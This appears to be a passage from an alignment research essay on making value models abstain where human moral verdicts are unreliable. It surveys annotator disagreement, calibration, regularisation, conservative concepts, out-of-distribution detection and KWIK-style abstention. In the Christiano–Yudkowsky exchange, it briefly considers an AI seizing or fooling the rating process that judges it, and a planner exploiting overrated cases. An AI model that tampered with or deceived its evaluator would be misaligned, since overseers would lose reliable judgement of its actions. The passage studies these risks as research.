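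Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two real datasets with several annotators per comparison. Annotators disagreed on 39% of comparisons in one and 24% in the other. Standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. New distributional models distinguished disputed comparisons from agreed ones better, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. AUROC here is the chance that a model ranks a random disputed comparison as more disputed than a random agreed one.

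But little of this disagreement was about morals. When Zhang and colleagues examined a sample by hand, the length of the answer was a factor in 38% of disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, and formatting, technical depth and unclear requests were also common factors. A value model that abstained whenever its range was wide would often abstain because people disagreed about how long an answer should be.

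### A perfect predictor of human verdicts

A model of human judgement can account fully for ignorance and disagreement and still miss human error. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) considers an oracle that predicts exactly what share of people will give each answer. The paper tests this oracle on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each answered by 100 people. The usual test of calibration counts the majority answer as correct, and by that test the oracle had an error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. The oracle always picked the majority answer, so it was scored as right every time, but its average confidence was only 75%.

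Baan and colleagues conclude that on questions with real disagreement, we should compare a model's probabilities with the spread of human answers. This is clearly better for predicting people. But an oracle that reproduces this spread exactly has no error by definition, so an oracle for ancient Athens would be perfectly calibrated while rating the slave market as almost certainly acceptable.

How much error we attribute to a model depends heavily on the reference we choose. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) sets out how a model's average surprise, measured against a chosen reference, splits into the reference's own entropy and the model's departure from it. Both models give the white lie 0.95. Measured against the survey, their surprise is 0.29 bits, all of it from the spread of people's answers. If the lie is in fact wrong and we measure the same prediction against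 that, the surprise is −log₂ 0.05 = 4.3 bits, all of it from the models' error.

The share of people who give an answer can differ greatly from the probability that it is correct. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that if mistakes are random, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows, so the share understates the probability. For example, if 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, about 60% of them vote for the right answer, but the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the vote still splits about 60 to 40, but the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

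If we have an answer key, we can find out which of these situations we are in. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, checked 39 datasets of human labels and found that vote shares were typically underconfident. In one dataset of 800 language questions with ten answers each, the average gap between vote share and accuracy was 17 percentage points. Dawid–Skene, a well-known alternative that weights votes by each annotator's estimated reliability, reduced the gap to 7 points but tended to be overconfident. Singer and colleagues can correct both methods, but only by fitting the correction to items with known answers.

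Moral questions have no answer key. Methods like Dawid–Skene don't need one because they infer annotators' reliability largely from the pattern of agreement, but this is risky when the majority is wrong. They would have rated an Athenian who objected to slavery as an unreliable annotator. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) has a related limit. Its model abstains when its prediction is far from the crowd's distribution of answers. This is sensible if the crowd is the standard, but for the white lie the prediction matches the crowd's distribution, so the model answers.

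### Labels of reliability

To learn that a verdict is unreliable, the model needs labels about the verdict as well as the case. The cheapest way to get labels about the verdict is to ask the same people to judge the same case again.

Suppose a survey that forces people to choose between two answers comes out 50–50. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that one anonymous answer per person can't distinguish between a population that answers at random, one made up of two fixed camps, and one in which everybody would rather say "neither" and tosses a coin. If we ask again, nobody in the fixed camps changes their answer, while half the people in each of the other populations do. A "neither" option then separates those two. More generally, the lasting part of the disagreement is proportional to how often two different people disagree minus how often one person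 disagrees with their own earlier answer. The proof assumes that people don't remember what they said before, and the tests used simulated data.

Their result also shows that repetition can reveal little about a consensus. As the vote approaches unanimity, there is less room for hidden camps or hidden "neithers", and at 100% there is none, but the verdict can still be wrong.

Agreement and stability sometimes go together. In one experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 82 people chose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions. Where nearly everyone agreed on the patient, individuals gave their usual answer 99% of the time, compared with 86–88% where people disagreed. But in the trolley cases, people agreed more about Switch than about Footbridge, and yet the order of the cases affected Switch more. A designer therefore can't rely on agreement alone and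 skip asking people the same question more than once.

Reordering the questions would reveal the human error in answers about the white lie. If the survey asks half the people in each order and records which, we can reuse the entropy formula with the two orders in place of the two models. The average answer is 0.75, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. Within each order the entropy averages 0.64 bits, so the remaining 0.17 bits come from the order of the questions, which has no bearing on whether lying is acceptable. If the designer randomises the order but doesn't keep a record of it, the model still outputs 0.75, but the effect of the order looks like ordinary disagreement.

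These labels also limit how confident the model should be, because people's verdicts on the lie, averaged over the two orders, are right at most 75% of the time. A designer could train a second output to predict such limits, or the chance that a verdict would stay the same after a change of order, a change of wording or a week's delay.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend checks of this kind for the data that developers use to train chatbots, and they found many inconsistent ratings. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harmfulness rating of 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety controls, but 0 to the same request in a different wording. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more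 than 30 points.

The less consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily correct, though. An annotator who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the pattern may be an effect of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators improves the resulting reward models. They also note that consistency checks can't detect when annotators interpret a question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can still be entirely consistent.

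A changed answer isn't always a mistake. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which patients should get a kidney, and found that answers to repeated questions changed about 6–20% of the time. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought mattered, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. The designer should trust the early answers if the cause was fatigue and the late ones if it was learning. The researchers conclude that we need to ask people for their reasons.

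Reflective judgements go further, because they record whether a verdict endures once people have heard the relevant facts and the best opposing arguments. They would expose the error of the villagers who blame a woman for a hailstorm. But they are slow and expensive to collect, so the model will have few of them and will have to extrapolate to cases that nobody has reflected on. Its ignorance about those cases weakens its estimates of reliability as well as its verdicts.

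People also can't find errors by reflection when those errors depend on facts nobody knows or arguments nobody has made. If they have a stake in the verdict, as the citizens of Athens did, they may reflect and still miss errors that others could point out immediately.

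## What regularisation can and cannot select

Labels of reliability are slow and expensive to collect, and orthonormal hoped, roughly, that regularisation could make a model doubtful in the right places without them. The regularisation penalty alone determines which of the four rules about the bred servant the model learns. But it has to leave the model confident about volunteers and prisoners and unsure about servants, and the designer has to choose it before anyone has thought of servants.

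### How units can settle a moral question

Regularised training minimises errors on the judged cases plus λ times a penalty. Designers usually measure the errors by the misfit, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule *h* gives to people's labels. With that choice, the penalty has a second meaning. By Bayes' theorem,

−log P(*h* given the labels) = −log P(labels given *h*) − log P(*h*) + a constant.

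The first term on the right is the misfit, and the second acts as the penalty. Minimising their sum therefore picks the most probable rule under a prior, a set of probabilities that the designer fixes before seeing any labels. Heavily penalised rules have low prior probability.

A very common penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which corresponds to a bell-shaped prior around zero for each weight. Consider a linear classifier for the two features from the earlier example:

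score = w₁ × wanting + w₂ × freedom
probability that the situation is good = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

If each feature is coded as +1 or −1, and λ is such that the volunteer scores 4 (a probability of 0.98), then w₁ + w₂ = 4. The weights (4, 0) give the wanting rule and (0, 4) the freedom rule, each with a penalty of 16. The weights (2, 2) have a penalty of only 8, the lowest possible, so training selects them. The servant, which was not in the training data, wants its situation but can't leave. It therefore scores 2 − 2 = 0, a probability of 0.5, which is the doubt that orthonormal wanted.

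Suppose the survey recorded wanting on a scale from −3 to +3, and the volunteers and prisoners all gave extreme answers. The volunteer scores 4 when 3w₁ + w₂ = 4, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are 1.2 and 0.4. The servant then scores 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2, so the model gives a 96% probability that the servant's situation is good. If the survey had used the longer scale for freedom instead, the probability would be 4%, even though the people, cases and verdicts would be the same.

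Engineers often rescale features to have the same spread, which would restore the 0.5 here. But rescaling wouldn't help if the survey had nine questions about a being's wishes and one about its freedom. If the nine answers always agree and each answer is +1 or −1, the smallest weights are 0.4 for every question, and the servant again scores 9 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 3.2. A model that takes text or video as input may well get many cues about what a being seems to want for every cue about whether it could leave.

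Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, retell a parable about a similar mistake. The US army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to recognise brightness. Brightness shows up in nearly every pixel, so a rule can detect it with tiny weights, much as with the nine questions about wishes. Taylor and colleagues say that a Bayesian learner, which keeps many rules and weights them by probability, could become unsure about a Soviet tank under clouds if it had a variable for how much the light matters, but having the right variables is the difficult part.

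Keeping many rules does reduce the mistake about the servant. The smallest-weights prior makes every direction of the pair (w₁, w₂) equally likely. With both features coded ±1, half of the directions that classify the volunteer and the prisoner correctly also classify the servant's situation as good. With wanting coded ±3, about 80% do. That is better than 96%, but which way the model leans still depends on the units.

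### Simplest, smallest and conservative concepts

A designer could penalise complicated rules instead of large weights. As we have seen, simplicity gives no reason to prefer either the wanting rule or the freedom rule. It also tends to produce categories with very unusual members. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI system that has to make screwdrivers after training on 10,000 scans of screwdrivers and 10,000 scans of other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may count extremely tiny screwdrivers, which may be cheaper to make. The smallest category that fits the data contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. A system that used it could never make a new screwdriver, because it can't copy any of them exactly.

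A conservative concept lies between these extremes. The article *Conservative concept boundary* on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, describes such a concept as having a boundary that is simple but admits as few cases as possible. Its first example is a secret category of numbers that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28.

| Category | New members it admits |
|---|---|
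| All odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹ |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | None |

The two middle categories are the conservative ones. Arbital treats primes as a slightly more complicated category than odd numbers, though the ranking depends on which ideas the learner starts with.

Arbital's main example is a burrito that is safe to eat. If the training set has no poisoned burritos, nothing in the data makes the simplest rule exclude them. Adding one that contains botulinum toxin may not teach the learner to exclude ricin, and adding ricin may not teach it to exclude radioactive iodine. The hope is that a narrow concept would exclude all three because none of the good burritos contained anything like them, so the designer would not have to list every poison. The concept also has to apply to the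 burritos themselves and not to pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look like a safe one, just as a bred servant and a volunteer might look the same on video.

One commenter under the article suggested that all this amounts to a simple classifier with a large penalty on false positives, perhaps a hundred times the penalty on false negatives. In the servant example, that penalty cannot distinguish between the four rules, because none of them makes an error on the judged cases. A penalty on the size of the category selects "both", because only one of the four combinations of wanting and freedom counts as good under that rule, compared with two under "wanting" or "freedom" and three under "either". If the designer learns a narrow concept of "bad" in the same way, it will contain only beings that neither want their situation nor can leave. The servant then falls outside both concepts,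 and the model can abstain.

However, the preference for small categories has no natural stopping point. Suppose all the judged cases also share eighteen other yes-or-no features, such as that nobody's desires were engineered, everyone lived on Earth, and everyone was born before 2020. Each feature that the learner adds as a condition halves the number of possible cases the category admits. If the designer sets a penalty of λ for each condition and a bonus of μ for each halving, the learner adds all eighteen conditions when μ is greater than λ. When μ is smaller, it adds none of them, and it also replaces "both" with wanting or freedom alone. It can't require natural desires without also excluding everyone born since 2020, unless the designer sets a lower penalty for conditions that matter morally.

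Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, that is, whether there is one right way for a concept to be neither too broad nor too narrow. The arithmetic supports their doubt. Even a suitably narrow concept can be a bad guide to values. In Arbital's account, an AI that learned a conservative concept of a smiling face might make real people smile by giving them heroin, because people already get pleasure from existing drugs. Arbital presents this as better than filling the world with microscopic smiley faces, but not as a solution.

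### Could a good learner manage without them?

Paul Christiano, who had doubted in 2015 that selecting for fit and simplicity would find human values, thought conservative concepts needed little special work. In a March 2016 comment (Christiano, 2016), he proposed keeping a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and making whatever is most likely to be a burrito. This works with the four rules about wanting and freedom, because a planner seeking the situation most likely to be good picks the volunteer's over the servant's.

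Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defended conservative concepts in these exchanges, wasn't convinced that the two approaches would always agree. Suppose the rejected burritos are stale and the accepted ones fresh. A learner might keep raising the probability by removing every trace of staleness, and end up with something unlike any burrito anyone has eaten. The learner might consider the hypothesis that burritos can be too fresh, but Yudkowsky saw no guarantee that it would. Even if a learner with enough imagination would avoid the problem, he thought building in conservatism directly might be easier for systems that are powerful but not far beyond humans.

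In a second comment, Christiano (2016) felt hopeless about the case where we merely hope that the AI will extend the word "burrito" to new objects as we intended. He contrasted this with the case where a burrito is whatever some real evaluation process would accept, given enough time. A learner that can form the concept "definitely a burrito" then has every incentive to make definite burritos, because they earn a high reward. The caution comes from ordinary learning, without a separate preference for narrow concepts.

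Yudkowsky asked whether this presupposed a rating machine that the AI could neither seize nor fool with a poison unknown to the machine's builders. Christiano replied that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito-maker. If the judge checks 1% of the burritos, it can use fifty times as much computation to check each one as the burrito-maker used to make it, and still use only half as much overall. He also called finding a strategy that lets such a judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

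Christiano's argument seems right to me in principle for burritos, because a laboratory can test them for poison. A value model would need a judge who is better at ethics than the people who supplied the labels. Reflective judgements are the nearest thing we have, and they are scarce. When the judge is wrong about an unfamiliar case, a learner trained on its ratings learns to be confidently wrong. A narrow concept might have excluded the case, so it protects somewhat against the judge's mistakes, but it also excludes many harmless cases.

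### Confidence far from the data

A designer could also penalise confidence wherever the model has little data. Ordinary neural networks can be badly overconfident there. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies a linear formula in each. A straight line out from the centre eventually enters a region and never leaves it. From then on, the gaps between the scores of the different classes grow in proportion to the distance. In almost every direction, the confidence in one class therefore approaches 100%, provided that no two classes have the same formula apart from a constant.

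The linear classifier behaves the same way. With both features coded ±1 and both weights equal to 2, the servant got a probability of 0.5 because its two features cancelled. A being with wanting at 1.5 and freedom at −1 scores 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. Multiplying both of its features by ten describes a being far more devoted and far more captive than any in the training set, and raises the score to 10 and the probability to 0.99995.

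The smallest-weights penalty reduces this overconfidence, and Hein and colleagues used it in all their experiments. But the theorem holds however small the weights are, so the penalty only increases the distance at which the network becomes confident. An abstention threshold doesn't help, because the model's confidence on these inputs is above any threshold. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixels have a fixed range, or to answers on a fixed scale.

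Other designs give uncertain predictions far from the data. In a radial basis function network, each training case adds a bump to the score, and the bumps fade with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that far from every training case, the network's probabilities are almost equal for all classes. A prior over functions, which directly specifies how scores at different points are related, can have a similar effect. A typical choice makes the scores of similar cases nearly equal and those of distant cases nearly independent, with an average of zero where there is no data.

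Both approaches need a definition of "far". For example, a model could score situations by adding a positive bump centred on the volunteer and an equal negative bump centred on the prisoner, each shrinking with distance *d* as e^(−γ*d*²), and scaled so that the volunteer again scores 4. With wanting coded ±3 and freedom ±1, the servant is at a squared distance of 4 from the volunteer and 36 from the prisoner. If γ = 1, the bumps are narrow and the probability that the servant's situation is good is 0.52. If γ = 0.1, the bumps are wider and the probability is 0.93. Both widths fit the judged cases equally well, so the designer has to choose γ, and therefore how confident the model is about the servant, without help from the data.

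### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Instead of defining distance, the designer can show the model examples on which it should be unsure. In outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, training minimises

misfit on ordinary cases + λ × departure from an even spread of probabilities on outliers.

For a value model with two verdicts, good and bad, an even spread gives each verdict a probability of 0.5. Hendrycks and colleagues described the aim as a more conservative concept of the ordinary cases.

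"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" trained networks to classify images, using a large collection of other images as outliers, and then tested them on kinds of outlier left out of training. With the alarm set to catch 95% of outliers, a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes raised false alarms on 34.9% of ordinary photographs after standard training and 9.5% after outlier exposure. A network for reading house numbers learned to flag emojis after exposure to photographs of natural scenes. The designer evidently doesn't have to foresee each strange case.

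The choice of outliers still mattered a great deal. Adding random noise to ordinary images didn't prepare the network for other kinds of outlier, and the variety of outliers mattered more than their number. With text, Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection by making the outliers more like the ordinary examples, because otherwise the network could learn to spot a superficial difference. If a designer used science fiction as the outliers for a value model, the model might learn to detect spaceships instead of cases where human moral judgement is unreliable.

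Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other, because it only had to learn features that separate the two. In one of their tests, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had to detect pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. Measuring how far a picture's features were from those of the training images gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, which gives 0.5. The training hadn't required the network to tell dogs from cats, just as training a value model on volunteers and prisoners doesn't require it to tell a volunteer from a willing servant.

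A network can also be given a third class for everything unfamiliar. One network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unfamiliar, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Outlier exposure improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on most of the benchmarks tested, but lowered accuracy by over ten percentage points on familiar objects in altered conditions. The equivalent for a value model would be misjudging an ordinary case of cruelty because it happened in an unfamiliar country.

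Li and colleagues found that Bayesian uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. As they added training data, the model became more certain of its parameters and worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. This happens when the data determine the parameters. Examples of volunteers and prisoners never distinguish the wanting rule from the freedom rule, so doubt about the servant would last. But a model with no feature for engineered desires would have no lasting doubt about them.

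Larger models with broader training have an advantage here because they learn more features. A language model trained on many texts about slavery and manipulation probably has some representation of the difference between a free choice and an engineered one. That makes the right penalty possible, but the designer still has to ensure that the model is uncertain about this difference and not about the thousands of other features it has learned.

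### Where the border comes from

Across eight image and text datasets, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that networks trained without outliers tended to revert to one constant answer as inputs became less like the training data. That answer was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the overall frequency of each label. This is the best evidence against what the results above suggest, that every such penalty requires information about where the model should be unsure. The paper's explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match the network's weights poorly, so the signal fades from layer to layer until only the network's built-in constants are left.

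Kang and colleagues used this to make a model cautious. They trained it to predict a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always answering with a label of frequency *p* gives an average reward of *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4, so abstaining is the best constant choice unless one label covers more than 80% of the cases. The designer sets the penalty for errors, and the model abstains on unfamiliar inputs without being specifically trained to do so.

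This result rules out the strictest version of the claim, but it gives a value model only limited protection. If 90% of the judged situations are good, the best constant choice is to approve, with an expected reward of 0.5, and a model that reverted to it would approve of the situations least like its training data. The pattern also failed on adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. The signal fades only if the network represents the input as unlike its training data. A contented servant shares most of its features with a contented volunteer, so there is little reason to expect the network to revert.

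Estimating how common each kind of case is in the training data doesn't provide a neutral border either, because, as Li and colleagues point out, probability density depends on the coordinates. Suppose one feature is the share of the day that a being works, and the training cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the density is the same at every value. If the designer records the square of that share instead, the density at a full day's work is a tenth of the density at a tenth of a day's work. A model that abstains on low-density cases might now abstain on the beings that work the most, though only the way their work is recorded has changed.

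This pattern has a theoretical explanation. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, by Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), proves that no method can reliably learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general, even if familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap, because a finite sample is compatible with too many different borders between them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) had likewise shown that no guarantee holds for every distribution of data.

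Detection becomes learnable under extra assumptions, such as a known minimum distance between the two kinds of case, or a density that changes smoothly for one kind. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that good results on benchmarks may reflect such properties of the data. For moral cases, a minimum distance is a substantial assumption, because whether the servant is far enough from the volunteer depends on how much weight the designer's measure of distance gives to the freedom to leave. Choosing that weight requires a moral judgement about how much that freedom matters.

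One way to supply the judgement is to use cases labelled unreliable as the outliers. A designer could penalise confidence on cases where people's verdicts changed with the order or wording of the questions, and leave it alone where their verdicts held steady. The model would then be trained to be less confident where human judgement is unreliable, rather than wherever a case is unusual. This training would still have to generalise to cases that no survey has covered, and the experiment with keyboards and porcupines gives reason to doubt that it would generalise far.

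Garov and Chaudhuri also describe a learner that needs no examples of unfamiliar cases. It is given a list of permitted pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. It checks every pair that could have produced its sample, and accepts a case only if none of those pairs would make the case unfamiliar. This learner never accepts an unfamiliar case as long as the true pair is on the list. But the designer has to write the list, and if it includes every border between familiar and unfamiliar that might be right, the learner may accept hardly anything.

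## Abstaining when rival hypotheses disagree

Garov and Chaudhuri's learner accepts a case only if the case would be familiar under every possibility on its list. A designer can similarly have the value model keep every rule that fits people's judgements, give a verdict where all those rules agree, and abstain where they don't. This requires no measure of distance and no examples of unfamiliar cases. The bred servant counts as doubtful because the rules that fit people's judgements disagree about it.

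### Knowing what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this idea into a formal framework, usually called KWIK after the paper's title. One of its simplest algorithms starts with a finite set of hypotheses and repeats four steps:

1. Take the next case and work out the verdict of every remaining hypothesis.
2. If they all agree, return that verdict.
3. If any two disagree, return "don't know" and get the correct verdict from a person.
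4. Discard every hypothesis that gave a different verdict.

The run below starts with the four rules that fit the volunteer and prisoner cases. It assumes people would judge both new situations bad.

| Next case | Rules for "good" | Rules for "bad" | Output | Label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another volunteer | all four | none | good | none | all four |
| Bred servant | wanting, either | freedom, both | don't know | bad | freedom, both |
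| Worker who hates a job but may quit | freedom | both | don't know | bad | both |
| Another bred servant | none | both | bad | none | both |

Every abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis but never the correct one, so a set of *N* hypotheses allows at most *N* − 1 abstentions. The limit for the four rules is three, but only two abstentions can occur because only two combinations of wanting and freedom are unjudged.

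Li and colleagues let an adversary choose the correct hypothesis from the set, then choose the cases and their order, and the learner still never gives a wrong verdict. This guarantee is much stronger than good performance on held-out cases. The model overrates no plan, so a planner that searches a billion plans for an overrated one will not find any.

Taylor and colleagues use the term inductive ambiguity identification for the wider task of noticing when the training data don't settle how to classify a new case, and asking people only then. If the army's tank classifier had kept one hypothesis about the type of tank and another about brightness, it would have abstained on the first photograph of an American tank in sunshine. A single label for that photograph would then have ruled out brightness. Taylor and colleagues also imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks as American ones after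 hearing about the classifier. Many guarantees in machine learning would then fail, because they depend on new photographs coming from the same source as the old ones. The KWIK guarantee doesn't depend on this, but it does require one of the learner's hypotheses to classify disguised tanks correctly.

The framework also covers labels that vary from person to person. The learner then estimates the probability of a "yes", and abstains until it has seen enough answers. To be within ε of the true probability, except with a chance of δ, it needs at most

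(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

abstentions on that kind of case. For an error of at most five percentage points with 95% certainty, this comes to 738. On the question of which patient should get a kidney, the learner would ask 738 people and then report with confidence that they are evenly split.

### What it costs never to be wrong

The guarantee depends on realisability, the assumption that the correct rule is among the hypotheses. All four rules classify the situation of a willing, free being as acceptable even if somebody engineered its desires. If engineered desires make a situation bad, the learner misclassifies this case without abstaining, and nobody corrects it because it receives labels only when it abstains.

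The learner can't detect that its set of hypotheses is inadequate. It abstains only when its hypotheses disagree, so with yes-or-no verdicts, at least one hypothesis matches whatever the person answers. The set therefore never becomes empty, and the learner eventually becomes confident about everything, however poor its original hypotheses were.

The labels must also be correct. Citizens of ancient Athens, if asked about the bred servant, would probably have called the situation good. The learner would then have discarded the freedom rule and "both", and no later evidence could have restored them.

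Li and colleagues left open the case where the correct rule is not among the hypotheses. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) studied it in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allowing even the best hypothesis to be slightly wrong. They found that learning can then be substantially slower, even for simple problems. Taylor and colleagues report that the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of features, even if every hypothesis is a weighted sum of those features.

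Including more hypotheses makes realisability more likely, but a large set can make the learner abstain very often even when it contains the correct rule. Imagine twenty yes-or-no features, all present for the volunteer and all absent for the prisoner. The designer is sure that the correct rule lists one or more of these features and counts a situation as good exactly when every listed feature is present. There are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible lists. Suppose all twenty features are in fact necessary, and the learner sees combinations with one feature present first, then those with two, and so on. Each new combination is good under the rule that lists exactly the features present, but not under the rule that lists all twenty. The learner therefore abstains on all 1,048,574 combinations that people haven't already judged.

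A learner that answers "bad" whenever it is unsure does far better. It starts by requiring all twenty features. Whenever someone points out that a situation it rejected was good, it drops the requirements that the situation didn't meet. It makes at most 19 mistakes, each of which is rejecting something good. Li and colleagues mention rules of this kind as an example of how much harder it can be to make no mistakes than to make a few. The example also supports the conservative concepts that Taylor and colleagues proposed, as long as the correct rule is a list of necessary conditions.

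In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum worked out in general how much permitting a few mistakes reduces abstentions. Their learner abstains only if enough of the remaining hypotheses support the less popular verdict, and otherwise goes with the majority. Each abstention therefore eliminates many hypotheses, and a mistake eliminates nearly all of them. Permitting one mistake reduces the maximum number of abstentions from *N* − 1 to about √(2*N*), which is roughly 1,450 for the million lists. Permitting three reduces it to 128.

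Allowing a mistake to avoid many abstentions makes sense if all mistakes are about equally bad. But suppose that exactly one of the million combinations is bad, and nobody knows which. A learner that is allowed one mistake never has to abstain. It approves every combination until it approves the bad one, and then it knows the rule. If approving that combination causes an irreversible catastrophe, the learner has avoided a million questions by allowing the one mistake it needed to prevent.

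### Guarantees on average

Most research on abstention accepts some errors and tries to keep them rare. In selective classification, which goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, a model answers some cases and rejects the rest. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and α for an abstention. If the model's confidence in its answer is *p*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so it should answer when *p* is greater than 1 − α. Setting α to 0.1 gives the 90% threshold used earlier. As the penalty for errors grows relative to the penalty for abstentions, the threshold approaches certainty. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the extreme case, in which the penalty is infinite for an error and finite for an abstention.

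Two numbers describe how well such a model does: coverage, the share of cases it answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If the model answers 9,900 out of 10,000 test cases and gets ten of them wrong, its coverage is 99% and its risk is about 0.1%. But both numbers are averages over the test cases, and a planner that can find one of those ten errors can use it in every plan. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about spammers, who need only one misclassified example because they can send it repeatedly.

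Conformal prediction is another way of controlling the average error rate. Suppose there are 99 judged cases and one new one. The program measures how strange each case looks together with its verdict. It tries each possible verdict on the new case and keeps those that don't put it among the five strangest of the hundred. The output is the set of verdicts it keeps, and if that set contains both "good" and "bad", the program has in effect abstained.

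The calculation assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If they are, the new case with its correct verdict is equally likely to have any rank, so the program drops the correct verdict at most 5% of the time. The program has an advantage over KWIK because it doesn't need a list of hypotheses that includes the correct one.

But the 95% applies to all cases together. If one case in a hundred is a bred servant, the program could be wrong about every servant and still be right more than 95% of the time. Exchangeability also fails when a planner chooses the case, because the planner picks it for its high score and the judged cases weren't picked that way. Taylor and colleagues rejected conformal prediction for their purposes partly because, even if exchangeability holds, one error in twenty cases is too many when a single error could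 be a disaster.

### Guarantees for cases that an optimiser chooses

To get a guarantee that still holds under a search, the designer has to drop the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) presents a working system that does without this assumption. The system translates questions about American geography into formal queries and, like a KWIK learner, answers only when every hypothesis that fits the training data gives the same output.

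Each hypothesis assigns some part of a query to each word, and the query for a sentence is the sum of those parts. Suppose the system is trained on translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". It can translate "area of Ohio" by adding the second and third translations and subtracting the first. Every hypothesis that fits the three examples gives this same result, so the system doesn't have to work out which word produces which part. There may be infinitely many such hypotheses, but Khani and colleagues proved that comparing two is enough if the second is chosen at random in the right way. If those two agree on a question, then with probability 1 all the others agree too.

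On 280 test questions, every answer the system gave was correct. It found 70% of the parts of the queries and 59% of the complete queries, compared with 91.1% for the best existing system, which didn't guarantee that any particular answer was correct. The word-by-word assumption wasn't strictly true of these questions, so the theory didn't guarantee the perfect precision. If the assumption holds, someone who picks questions to cause trouble can only make the system abstain more often.

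The equivalent assumption for a value model would be that each moral consideration adds a fixed amount to the score. The model would then need far fewer questions. With twenty features, exact scores for the volunteer, the prisoner and nineteen other well-chosen cases would determine the scores of all the other combinations. But people seldom give exact scores, and considerations don't always combine this way. For example, how much a being's wishes count may depend on who put them there. If the model assumed they did, its hypotheses would all agree about the bred servant, and they could all be wrong.

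Goldwasser and colleagues proved a guarantee of a different kind. They allow some errors, but place no restriction at all on the test cases. The adversary may know the training data, the correct rule and the algorithm. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a rule that fits the judged cases.
2. Let the adversary submit a whole batch of unlabelled cases.
3. Look for a second rule that agrees with the first on the judged cases, or nearly all of them, but disagrees with it on many cases in the batch.
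4. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree, and repeat the search until no such second rule remains.

Suppose the first rule is the wanting rule, and the batch contains 700 volunteers and 300 bred servants. The freedom rule fits the judged cases just as well but gives the opposite verdict on all 300 servants, so the method abstains on them.

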